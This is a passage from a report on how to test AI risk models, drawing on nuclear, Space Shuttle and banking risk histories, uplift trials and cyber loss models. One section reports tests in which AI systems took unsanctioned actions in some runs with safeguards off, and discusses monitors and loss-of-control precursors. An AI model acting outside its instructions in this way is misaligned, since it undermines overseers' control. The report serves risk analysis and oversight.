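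A defender can reply that decision-makers must use someone's estimate, so even a weak reason to prefer one forecaster is better than none, and short-range records could help set the weights. With equal weights, the tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100 average 1.7%. Giving 80% of the weight to the superforecasters lowers this to 0.9%, and giving 80% to the experts raises it to 2.5%. These two estimates differ by less than a factor of three, even though each strongly favors one group. But this range only reflects disagreement between the groups, and the true risk could lie well outside it if both make the same mistake.

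Superforecasters and experts are closer on less extreme harms. In the institute's 2026 results, the median superforecaster gave a slightly higher probability than the median expert to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, so superforecasters are not more sceptical about every kind of harm from AI. The 2022 disagreement was about far larger harms, for which a record of forecasting smaller events helps least.

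The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one. The institute can also check then whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate hold different views on extinction from those whose two-year forecasts were accurate. If they do, there will be a better reason to weight their views differently, but still no direct test of the probabilities they give for extinction.

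## What other industries found when they compared risk models with what happened

Nuclear engineers, NASA and banks used probabilistic risk models long before AI developers did. They have since had accidents and losses of the kinds they modelled, so we can compare some of their estimates with what happened.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how often a reactor's core would melt. It focused on melting because only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the rule of three, this record could rule out only melt rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

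Rasmussen's team therefore built event trees and fault trees and filled them in with failure data for parts such as pumps, pipes and valves. Analysts can also use data from similar systems to assess new designs. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that reactors on early US Navy submarines were the best source of experience for the first nuclear power plants.

The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980. They thought accident probabilities could be off by roughly a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. They admitted that nobody could prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. Their summary for the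 public put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

After a long controversy over these figures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group in 1977 that included past critics and defenders of the study. In its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group called the method sound but found the error bounds "greatly understated". It couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low.

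A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows why it was hard to judge whether Rasmussen's team had estimated the risk too high or too low. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, which disabled several safety systems at once. The review group thought the team had handled such common-cause failures inadequately, which would make the estimate too low. But the plant's operators improvised a way to keep the core cool. The team had not allowed for this kind of improvisation, which would make the estimate too high, and nobody had the data to tell which error was larger.

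Lewis and colleagues also criticized the statistics, and were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. They found the calculations too hard to follow for outside experts to review them properly. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. Lewis agreed with an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

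The industry accepted part of this criticism in its reply. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* estimated that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. But it argued that the central estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by a factor of four or more. The two sides therefore still disagreed about whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk.

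### What Three Mile Island confirmed and exposed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the review group's findings in January 1979. On 28 March, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

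Rasmussen's team had identified transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down), small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. All three occurred at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's researchers and rule-makers gave these risks too little priority. The study had identified the right weaknesses, even though nobody could confirm that its estimate of total risk was accurate.

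The team had also estimated that a typical core melt would kill fewer than one person and do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and the accident caused no known deaths. But the damage figures left out the plant itself, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. A government worried about public health and a company worried about bankruptcy could therefore judge the same estimate differently.

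The accident also exposed a gap in the fault trees. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the core melt mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. Rasmussen's team had not included this factor when they estimated how often emergency cooling would fail. They had counted operator errors such as forgetting a step, but it is much harder to list the ways misleading instruments might cause trained people to choose the wrong action.

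The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor in 1977, when the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the problem in time. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear account of the incident. The precursor programme that American regulators started in 1979, following the Lewis review, was meant to catch such warnings.

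A single accident could not show how far wrong the core-melt estimate was. Assuming American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one melt would have been 2.5% at the study's rate and 22% at a rate of 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. This favours the higher rate by about nine to one, but some defenders of the estimate disagreed. In the journal *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the estimate with data from American, foreign and naval reactors, and concluded that it could not be too low.

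### How many core melts should we count?

The next accidents were at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000, which is four times the study's estimate. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five melts, or one per 3,000 reactor-years.

Roughly 420 reactors have operated in the 12 years since that count, without another core melt. This brings the total to about 20,000 reactor-years.

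| Count | Rate to 2014 | Multiple of the 1975 estimate | Rate to 2026 | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Fukushima as three melts | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

The study's range ended at 1 in 4,000. In 2014, the accident record was inside that range if Fukushima counted as one accident, but outside it if Fukushima counted as three. The record is now inside the range if Fukushima counts as one accident and at the edge of the range if it counts as three.

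The right count depends on the use. The study estimated melts per reactor, so counting five gives the fairer comparison with its average. A government that wants to know how often the world will have a nuclear disaster should count three. Anyone testing whether the excess could be due to chance should also count three, because the three melts at Fukushima were not independent. One tsunami flooded the backup power for all three reactors. If each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a given year, the chance of all three melting that year would be 1 in 8 trillion.

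Critics can point out that the record is worse than the estimate on either count. They can also argue for counting more accidents, since some fuel melted at France's Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the accident probabilities that American regulators rely on incomplete and inaccurate, and objects that regulators have used them to justify cutting safety margins. This is a stronger complaint than calling the numbers uncertain, because an estimate that is too low does more harm when people use it to remove protection.

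Defenders of the study reply that it covered two types of American water-cooled reactor, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years were correct, the chance of at least one by now would be about 20%, so the American record alone gives no strong reason to reject it. The world record is not decisive either, because at that rate the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 8%.

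The industry also argues that reactors have improved. For this reason, Rasmussen's team warned against applying their estimate to the reactors of the year 2000. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since, which fits that claim. But even if the accident rate had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance that at least two of three accidents would fall in the first fifth of the record.

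Benjamin and colleagues use the first 4,000 reactor-years to suggest that the early risk may have been ten times the study's estimate. This probably overstates the early risk, because they end the period soon after an accident. They also argue that only Fukushima came from a known type of risk, and that the rate of accidents from known types of risk was therefore close to the study's estimate. Counting only those accidents may be fair to the engineers who built the fault trees, but people living near a reactor are also exposed to the accidents that the engineers left out.

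Later assessments of five American plants added some of what was missing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that experience had revealed new failures, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and unexpected links between systems, as well as new ways to recover from an accident. It also advised caution about any estimated rate of core damage below 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. Showing that reactors had reached even that level would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about 750 years for 400 reactors. Modern reactors may be this safe, but the evidence for it comes from models.

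### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions and lost the shuttle and its crew on two of them. Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the first Space Shuttle accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. In 1996 a senior NASA official put the agency's earlier estimate at 1 in 10,000 instead, in the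 Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

Two Shuttle losses in 135 flights give an average of 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. This is a rare case where the record clearly settles a dispute about a catastrophic risk, because the estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 and NASA continued to fly the Shuttle, which added to the record.

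Before Challenger's last flight in January 1986, the Shuttle's own record gave almost no help in choosing between the managers' figure and the engineers'. The Shuttle had flown safely 24 times, which was only 1.3 times as likely if the managers' figure was right as if the engineers' was. The managers could have used better evidence, such as a review Feynman cited of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The Shuttle's boosters were better than many of those rockets, but there was no good reason to think they were thousands of times better.

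Managers had also misread near misses. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seal to burn at all, so any erosion showed that they did not understand the seal. Paté-Cornell describes similar reasoning before BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, when the crew felt reassured because several near misses had not led to disaster.

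Later NASA studies used what had been learned over 30 years to reconstruct the risk of each flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then fell mostly in steps after accidents had revealed the main causes. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper account quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By these figures, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

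But the reconstructed figures are also model outputs. If the newspaper's figures are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew how the two Shuttles were lost may have given those failures too much weight.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed risk assessment would have found without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. The reconstructed risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what such an assessment would have given. If the true risk was 1 in 10, analysts would have reported about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 10,000.

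The risk could also rise without anyone noticing. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle, and the reconstruction shows that the total risk rose by about 80%. An estimate made before that change would have been out of date, even though the vehicle looked much the same.

NASA had avoided numerical risk assessment partly because an earlier estimate was far too pessimistic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a study for the Apollo programme put the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. Six of the seven attempts to land succeeded. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of that result would be about 1 in 10 million. A risk model that is far too pessimistic can also do harm, because people may stop using such models.

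Some risk assessments were useful without accurately estimating the total risk. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck found that about 15% of the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. They also identified foam insulation falling from the tank as a source of damage. Columbia was lost when foam struck a different part of the heat shield, a panel on the edge of the wing. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had not predicted that accident, but they had identified a hazard that needed more attention.

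### Testing a bank's model over 250 trading days

Banks can test their value-at-risk models every trading day. Value-at-risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's 99% value-at-risk is $50 million, it should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is called an exception, and a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

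The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, sorts the results into three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the bank faces no penalty. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, and the bank normally has to hold more capital against trading losses. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and regulators presume the model is flawed.

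If exceptions are independent, the number of them follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k exceptions, when each day has a probability p of producing one, is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the terms for each zone gives these probabilities:

| True daily chance of an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
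|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, so the model is correct | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model that predicts large losses half as often as they occur has a 44% chance of passing, while a correct model has an 11% chance of failing. The committee could catch more bad models by lowering the limit from four exceptions to three, but it would penalize 24% of correct ones. A regulator would need around 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, to tell a 1% frequency of large losses from a 2% frequency with an error rate of about 5% in each direction. By then the bank would have changed its investments and its model.

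Counting exceptions also ignores their size. Two banks with a value-at-risk of $50 million could each have three exceptions and be in the green zone, even if one bank lost $55 million each time and the other lost $2 billion. For loans, the Basel formula aims to give banks enough capital for all but the worst year in 1,000. Nobody can backtest that, because confirming it by the rule of three would take 3,000 years without a loss that exceeded the capital.

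### What 2008 added

During the financial crisis, several large banks recorded far more than ten exceptions in a year. The test detected that their models were wrong, but only after the losses had begun.

In 2008, UBS published an account of how it had lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages by the end of 2007. Much of the loss came from complex securities rated AAA, the highest credit rating. UBS calculated their value-at-risk from five years of price movements for products with that rating. Those prices had been very stable, so the bank's enormous holdings added little to its measured risk. A backtest over the same years would have shown no problem, because the data included no nationwide fall in house prices.

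A wrong model is a much more likely explanation for the losses than the extreme bad luck that some people in the industry described. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, spoke of price moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, as the model assumed, a loss of even five standard deviations would happen about once in 14,000 years. Many funds held similar investments and sold them at the same time, so each sale pushed down prices and forced others to sell.

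Regulators responded by making banks calculate their risk as if markets were under stress, using data from a period such as 2008. The Basel Committee later replaced value-at-risk in its capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which reflects how large the worst losses are. But the stressed period still has to come from historical data, so it can't represent a kind of crisis that hasn't happened yet.

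### Independent challenge in banking

Besides backtesting, the Basel Committee's current standard for trading risk requires qualified people who did not develop a model to validate it before use, after any significant change, and periodically. Since May 2024, British regulators have applied broader principles, under which banks should have validators who independently challenge how colleagues build and use models.

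In 2011, American regulators issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of banks' models by people with the knowledge to find a model's weaknesses, incentives to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. They expected validators to examine a model's reasoning and assumptions, monitor its use, and compare its outputs with outcomes. Where outcomes would take years to arrive, the regulators still asked for a backtest but told banks to add checks over shorter periods.

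Even a required independent review can fail if the reviewers don't have enough time and authority. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase introduced a new value-at-risk model for one of its trading units, and the unit's reported risk fell by about half. The model's developer had worked under pressure to finish it, and the bank's reviewers had approved it without testing it thoroughly enough. The bank later found that a spreadsheet divided a number by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year.

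### Which lessons carry over to AI

Reactor engineers, NASA and banks had several advantages that people who model AI risk mostly lack.

| Condition | Reactors | Space Shuttle | Bank trading | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design is stable | For decades, with upgrades | For years, with redesigns | Investments change daily | New systems arrive within months |
| Analysts know the components | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mainly those outside the AI system |
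| Component data exist | Pumps, valves and pipes | Engines and earlier rockets | Daily prices | Very few |
| Nobody is trying to cause the harm | Apart from sabotage | Yes | Mostly, but traders react to one another | Not for misuse |

The largest errors in these industries' risk models came from missing scenarios, shared causes and human action. More accurate calculations would not have fixed models that left out the misleading control-room light or the foam strike. The same problems are probably worse for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and limit the ways a system might fail, whereas frontier AI systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments.

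One possible response is to search for scenarios more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others in which analysts examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths to harm in both directions and report bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. This method should find more scenarios than a list of familiar attacks. But Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident paths and still left out the misleading instruments at Three Mile Island.

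Another response is to add a margin for the scenarios that analysts have missed. Benjamin and colleagues suggest one based mainly on the history of spaceflight. For a new technology built under significant time pressure by an organisation that treats cost or schedule as at least as important as safety, they would add four times the known risk. Under extreme time pressure, they would add up to nine times the known risk. These margins would raise the worm tree's 1% a year to about 5% in the first case and up to about 10% in the second.

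Applying those multiples to AI would be hard to defend. In the launch programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found the cause of each failure and removed it. AI developers can't rely on repeated catastrophes to learn what to fix. The multiples also assume a competent estimate of the known risk, based on data for real components. The launch history is a good reason to expect an AI risk model to leave out more risk than it includes, but we can't use it to estimate how much more.

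Shared causes of failure are easier to act on. After Fukushima, anyone estimating the risk at a site with several reactors had to consider what could disable all of them at once. AI developers can likewise look for what could disable filters, monitors and human reviewers together when they all depend on one AI system or one small team. They can do this without a long record of failures, but they need one to estimate the probability of shared failures.

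A ranking of weaknesses is often more reliable than an estimate of total risk, because an error that affects every scenario equally doesn't change their order. If all the accident rates in a reactor study are five times too low, the most likely accident is still at the top of the list, and engineers can fix its cause without knowing its exact probability. Rasmussen's team found that a faulty arrangement of valves was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and Lewis and colleagues report that operators had already dealt with it. However, a ranking covers only the scenarios on the list, and it can be wrong if some estimates are much worse than others.

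Attackers make rankings less useful. Suppose three routes to the same disaster have annual probabilities of 10%, 8% and 1%. If these are independent accidents, removing the first cuts the total risk from 18% to 9%. If they are success rates for a criminal who makes one attempt a year and chooses the best route, removing the first cuts the risk only from 10% to 8%, because the criminal can learn about the new safeguard and switch to the second route. AI modellers therefore need to recalculate the ranking after each change and include attackers' next-best options. The nuclear approach should carry over better to unintended failures, such as an AI system deleting a hospital's records by mistake.

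For AI, backtesting is useful only for frequent losses. A model of weekly ransomware losses could be used to estimate a level that losses should exceed in one week out of ten. About five exceptions a year would then be expected, enough to reveal a very bad model. But the bank's figures show that such a test is slow to detect a twofold error even with 250 observations, and an AI system might be replaced before the year ended. UBS's accurate record in calm conditions also gave no evidence about the losses that mattered most.

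Independent review doesn't need a stable design or a long record, so it transfers to AI better than any of the statistical tests. Before the Three Mile Island accident, reviewers read the Reactor Safety Study's assumptions and calculations and found that it expressed too much confidence in its results. Reviewers of AI risk models would need to see the same things, including how experts' answers became inputs and which scenarios the modellers left out. They would also need enough knowledge of AI systems to challenge the developers, and enough authority to delay a decision. Without that access, knowledge and authority, they could approve a flawed model, as reviewers at JPMorgan Chase did.

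Other protections are still needed alongside reviewers' judgements. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the most serious failures. A reactor has a containment building however unlikely its designers think a core melt is, and at Three Mile Island that building limited the harm from an accident that the operators had made worse. Similar guarantees are hard to give for current AI systems because developers can't prove how the systems will behave. Limits on what a system can access, such as keeping it off a hospital's network, are closer to a containment building, provided the limits hold.

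Incident reports improved the models in all these industries, but some fixes lasted better than others. After the Columbia accident, NASA began scanning each Shuttle's surface in orbit, which could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids as well as from foam. Repairing one piece of foam would have protected only against that failure. Similarly, when AI developers respond to an incident by training one system not to repeat a mistake, the next system may still make it. If they also find that their monitors missed the mistake and improve the monitoring of every system, the safeguard and the evidence about it are more likely to remain useful when the system is replaced.

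## Testing the parts of an AI risk model

Researchers can test many of the assumptions behind an AI risk model's estimate of a catastrophe, even though they can't test the estimate itself. An experiment can show that a model exaggerates how much AI helps a novice, and crime figures can show that a predicted surge in attacks did not happen. Such tests can refute an assumption more easily than they can confirm it, so it helps to ask what result would disprove each assumption.

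### Experiments on a single input

In Active Site's laboratory trial, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 5.2% of novices with language models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Many more succeeded at individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for these tasks and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

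Suppose a modeller had assumed before the trial that AI triples a novice's chance of success at a laboratory task, and was 95% sure that the true factor was between 1 and 9. She can combine this belief with the pooled estimate by taking logarithms, which turn both into approximate bell curves, and weighting each by one over its variance:

| | Uplift | Logarithm | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
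| Her assumption | 3 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| The trial | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| Combined | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 12.8 |

Her new 95% range is about 1.0 to 2.9. The trial nearly rules out a tenfold uplift for these people, tasks and AI systems, and its results favour no uplift over a tripling by about nine to one. But the results don't distinguish a doubling from no effect, since the pooled estimate fits both about equally well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, the organisers would have needed about 640 participants, four times as many as they had.

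An interval that looks fairly narrow for one task can become very wide in a risk model. If an attack requires five such steps, each with a low starting success rate and the same uplift, the combined uplift is 1.4⁵, or about 5. The limits of the interval become 0.74⁵ and 2.62⁵, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 80% to a roughly 120-fold increase in the attack's success rate.

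The participants used AI systems from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with systems released in 2026. To estimate the uplift from current systems, the modeller has to give the trial less weight. If she thinks their uplift could be up to three times higher or lower than that of the systems in the trial, her combined estimate becomes 2.2 instead of 1.7, with a range of 0.9 to 5.0. This still assumes that uplift is as likely to have fallen as risen, which is hard to defend when AI systems are improving. RAND's experiments on hacking show how quickly such results can become outdated, because AI agents soon enabled novices to do tasks they couldn't do with 2025 chatbots.

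Experiments also can't include some of the people who matter most. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic uplift study in which a government's best hackers attack espionage targets. They prefer benchmarks partly because experts can use them to estimate the risk from AI systems that don't exist yet, which no trial can measure. However, those estimates need testing too.

Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's results with the risk model's estimate before adding those results to the model. If a modeller first replaces her estimate of threefold uplift with the trial's result, she can't then cite the agreement between the model and the trial as evidence that the model works.

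### Backtesting on ordinary losses

Cybercrime is frequent enough that models of it can be backtested. SaferAI's cyber models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. All four factors affect ordinary losses as well as disasters. When SaferAI presented the models online in 2026, it had not yet compared them with incident data, though it described doing so as essential.

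A fair backtest needs data that the modellers didn't use. Murray and colleagues estimated how well attackers perform without AI mostly from figures covering the previous two or three years. If the models reproduced the losses in those years, that would mainly show that the team had entered the figures correctly.

The comparison also has to allow for luck, because the ranges in SaferAI's results express uncertainty about the average annual loss and leave out variation from year to year. For example, a kind of attack might do $1 billion of damage and happen in one year out of ten. A modeller who knew this exactly would give an average of $100 million a year with no uncertainty, but the loss in any given year would be either zero or $1 billion. Before comparing the model with a year's losses, the tester has to simulate how many attacks occur and how much each one costs.

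Poor reporting can hide a real change or create a false one. Attackers publish little about their failures, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Suppose successful attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year while the share that victims report falls from 30% to 20%. The number of reported attacks would stay at 300, and a model that correctly predicted a 50% rise would appear to be wrong. A prediction of a tenfold rise is much easier to refute, because the share reported would have to fall by 90% to hide it.

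Even perfect records would not show how many attacks AI caused. An investigator may find that a criminal used a chatbot to write an email, but the criminal might have written a good enough one without it. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't is little help, since the two groups probably differ in skill and money. The group that doesn't use AI is also disappearing. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20% and every attacker uses it, the data from those attacks would give researchers no way to estimate the original 10%.

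Modellers can avoid some of these problems by comparing kinds of attack. SaferAI's models imply that AI greatly increases successful ransomware attacks on small companies but only modestly increases those on large ones. Suppose reported attacks rise by a factor of 2.5 for small companies and 1.25 for large ones. If better reporting explains a 25% rise in both groups, the real factors are 2 and 1, but the ratio between them is unchanged. If attacks on large companies grew just as fast as those on small ones, that would be evidence against the prediction. This comparison can't confirm the total increase, and it would mislead if a new law made only large companies report attacks.

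A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The cyber models assume that attackers can use capable AI systems without restriction and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. If losses stay flat, AI may be less useful to criminals than the experts thought, safeguards may be keeping criminals out, or defenders may have adapted. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend recording the best open systems, which anyone can download, separately from the best closed ones, because they allow different uses. That would help separate the first two explanations, since developers can't withdraw an open system from criminals who have already downloaded it.

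### Incidents as precursors

Analysts can treat an AI system acting outside its instructions as a precursor in a model of how people might lose control of such systems. A report of one incident rarely includes the number of similar runs that had no problems, so analysts can't calculate a rate from it.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from tests with safeguards switched off. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. These results can refute a model that assumes a much lower rate under the same conditions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of ten or more such runs would be less than one in a million.

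The 8% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs to know how often real tasks give an AI system a similar opportunity, and how often safeguards fail to stop it. Two sets of made-up but plausible figures give very different answers:

| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the tests | 8% | 8% |
| Real tasks with a similar opportunity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
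| Actions that safeguards fail to stop | 5% | 50% |
| Rate in ordinary use | 4 in 1 million | 4 in 1,000 |

The test's statistical interval spans a factor of three, while these two cases differ by a factor of 1,000. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval but not the gap between the cases. Repeating the test with safeguards on would help more, because it would replace one of the invented numbers with a measurement.

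The rate in real use could exceed 8%, even though the safeguards were off during testing. A real task may last much longer than a test or involve many agents at once, and a user may deliberately encourage the behaviour. The interval allows only for chance differences between runs like these, so a different AI system or set of tasks could have a rate well outside it.

Analysts can learn little about severity from a count of unsanctioned actions. Some may be trivial, and even a serious one can't harm the public in a closed test environment, so the tests provide no direct evidence about the last steps towards a catastrophe. Analysts would learn more if each report recorded how far the system got and what stopped it. Ten actions that ended because the system happened to fail at the next step are more worrying than ten that a monitor caught at once, since the latter are evidence that the monitor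 works.

Developers have reasons to keep incidents private, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers highlight their successes. The participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports because airlines and others hesitated to share them with regulators. A similar body for AI would give modellers more data on precursors, but to turn the reports into rates, they would also need figures on how much people use each system.

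### Checks inside the model

Some checks need no outside data. Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the worm tree, the expected number of worms that cause more than $10 billion of damage is 0.01 a year. With some invented ranges for the inputs, it changes as follows:

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Worms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
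| Attack code works | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| Worm escapes | 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| Damage exceeds $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.001 to 0.03 |

An error in the chance of escape hardly changes the result here, while an error in the chance of extreme damage can change it by a factor of 30. The modeller should therefore spend her next research grant on the damage estimate, if she can find a way to study it. SaferAI's cyber models have no single factor that matters so much more than the others. Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution of total risk would change if they knew one of the four main factors exactly. They found that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so even an excellent experiment on one factor would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

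Sensitivity analysis can't reveal the importance of something the modeller has left out. For simplicity, SaferAI assumed that routes missing from its models would never succeed. It also assumed that capability tests accurately measure what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance that tests understate capabilities would, if included, affect the results more than any other parameter. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the tests have missed something that makes the risk ten times higher, the expected risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 times the model's figure.

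Shapley values divide an increase in risk among the factors that contribute to it. Suppose that without AI there are 100 successful attacks a year costing $1 million each, and that with AI there are 200 costing $3 million each. Total annual damage rises from $100 million to $600 million. The amount attributed to each factor depends on which one we change first, so the Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

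| Order | Credit to number of attacks | Credit to damage per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks changes first | $100 million | $400 million |
| Damage per attack changes first | $300 million | $200 million |
| Average (Shapley value) | $200 million | $300 million |

The cyber models multiply their factors, so Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the risk. The order of the factors then makes no difference, and each factor's credit is the logarithm of the multiple by which it increased. In the example, the factor that doubles gets ln 2 = 0.69, or 39% of the total, and the factor that triples gets ln 3 = 1.10, or 61%. Across SaferAI's nine models, no factor was consistently the main driver, and the number of attempts per attacker never was.

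Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the ranking of factors stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. If the number of attackers ranks first with one panel's answers and last with another's, a government shouldn't base its cyber defences on either ranking. A stable ranking supports the advice based on it, but it isn't evidence that the total is right. Suppose the true increases in the example are fourfold and ninefold, but every panel says twofold and threefold. The shares are 39% and 61% in both cases, because ln 4 and ln 9 are twice ln 2 and ln 3. The ranking would be stable, but the model would give a sixfold increase in risk instead of a 36-fold one.

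Shares can also make a trivial change look important. If AI raises one factor by 20% and lowers another by 20%, total risk falls by only 4%. But because SaferAI scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%, the two factors would get 45% and −55%. Readers of such a chart also need to see the change in total risk.

SaferAI also checked whether its simulated experts gave consistent uplift estimates when using different benchmarks. For AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, the estimates based on the two benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the same language model made both sets of estimates, so both could contain the same error.

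### Testing the reviewers

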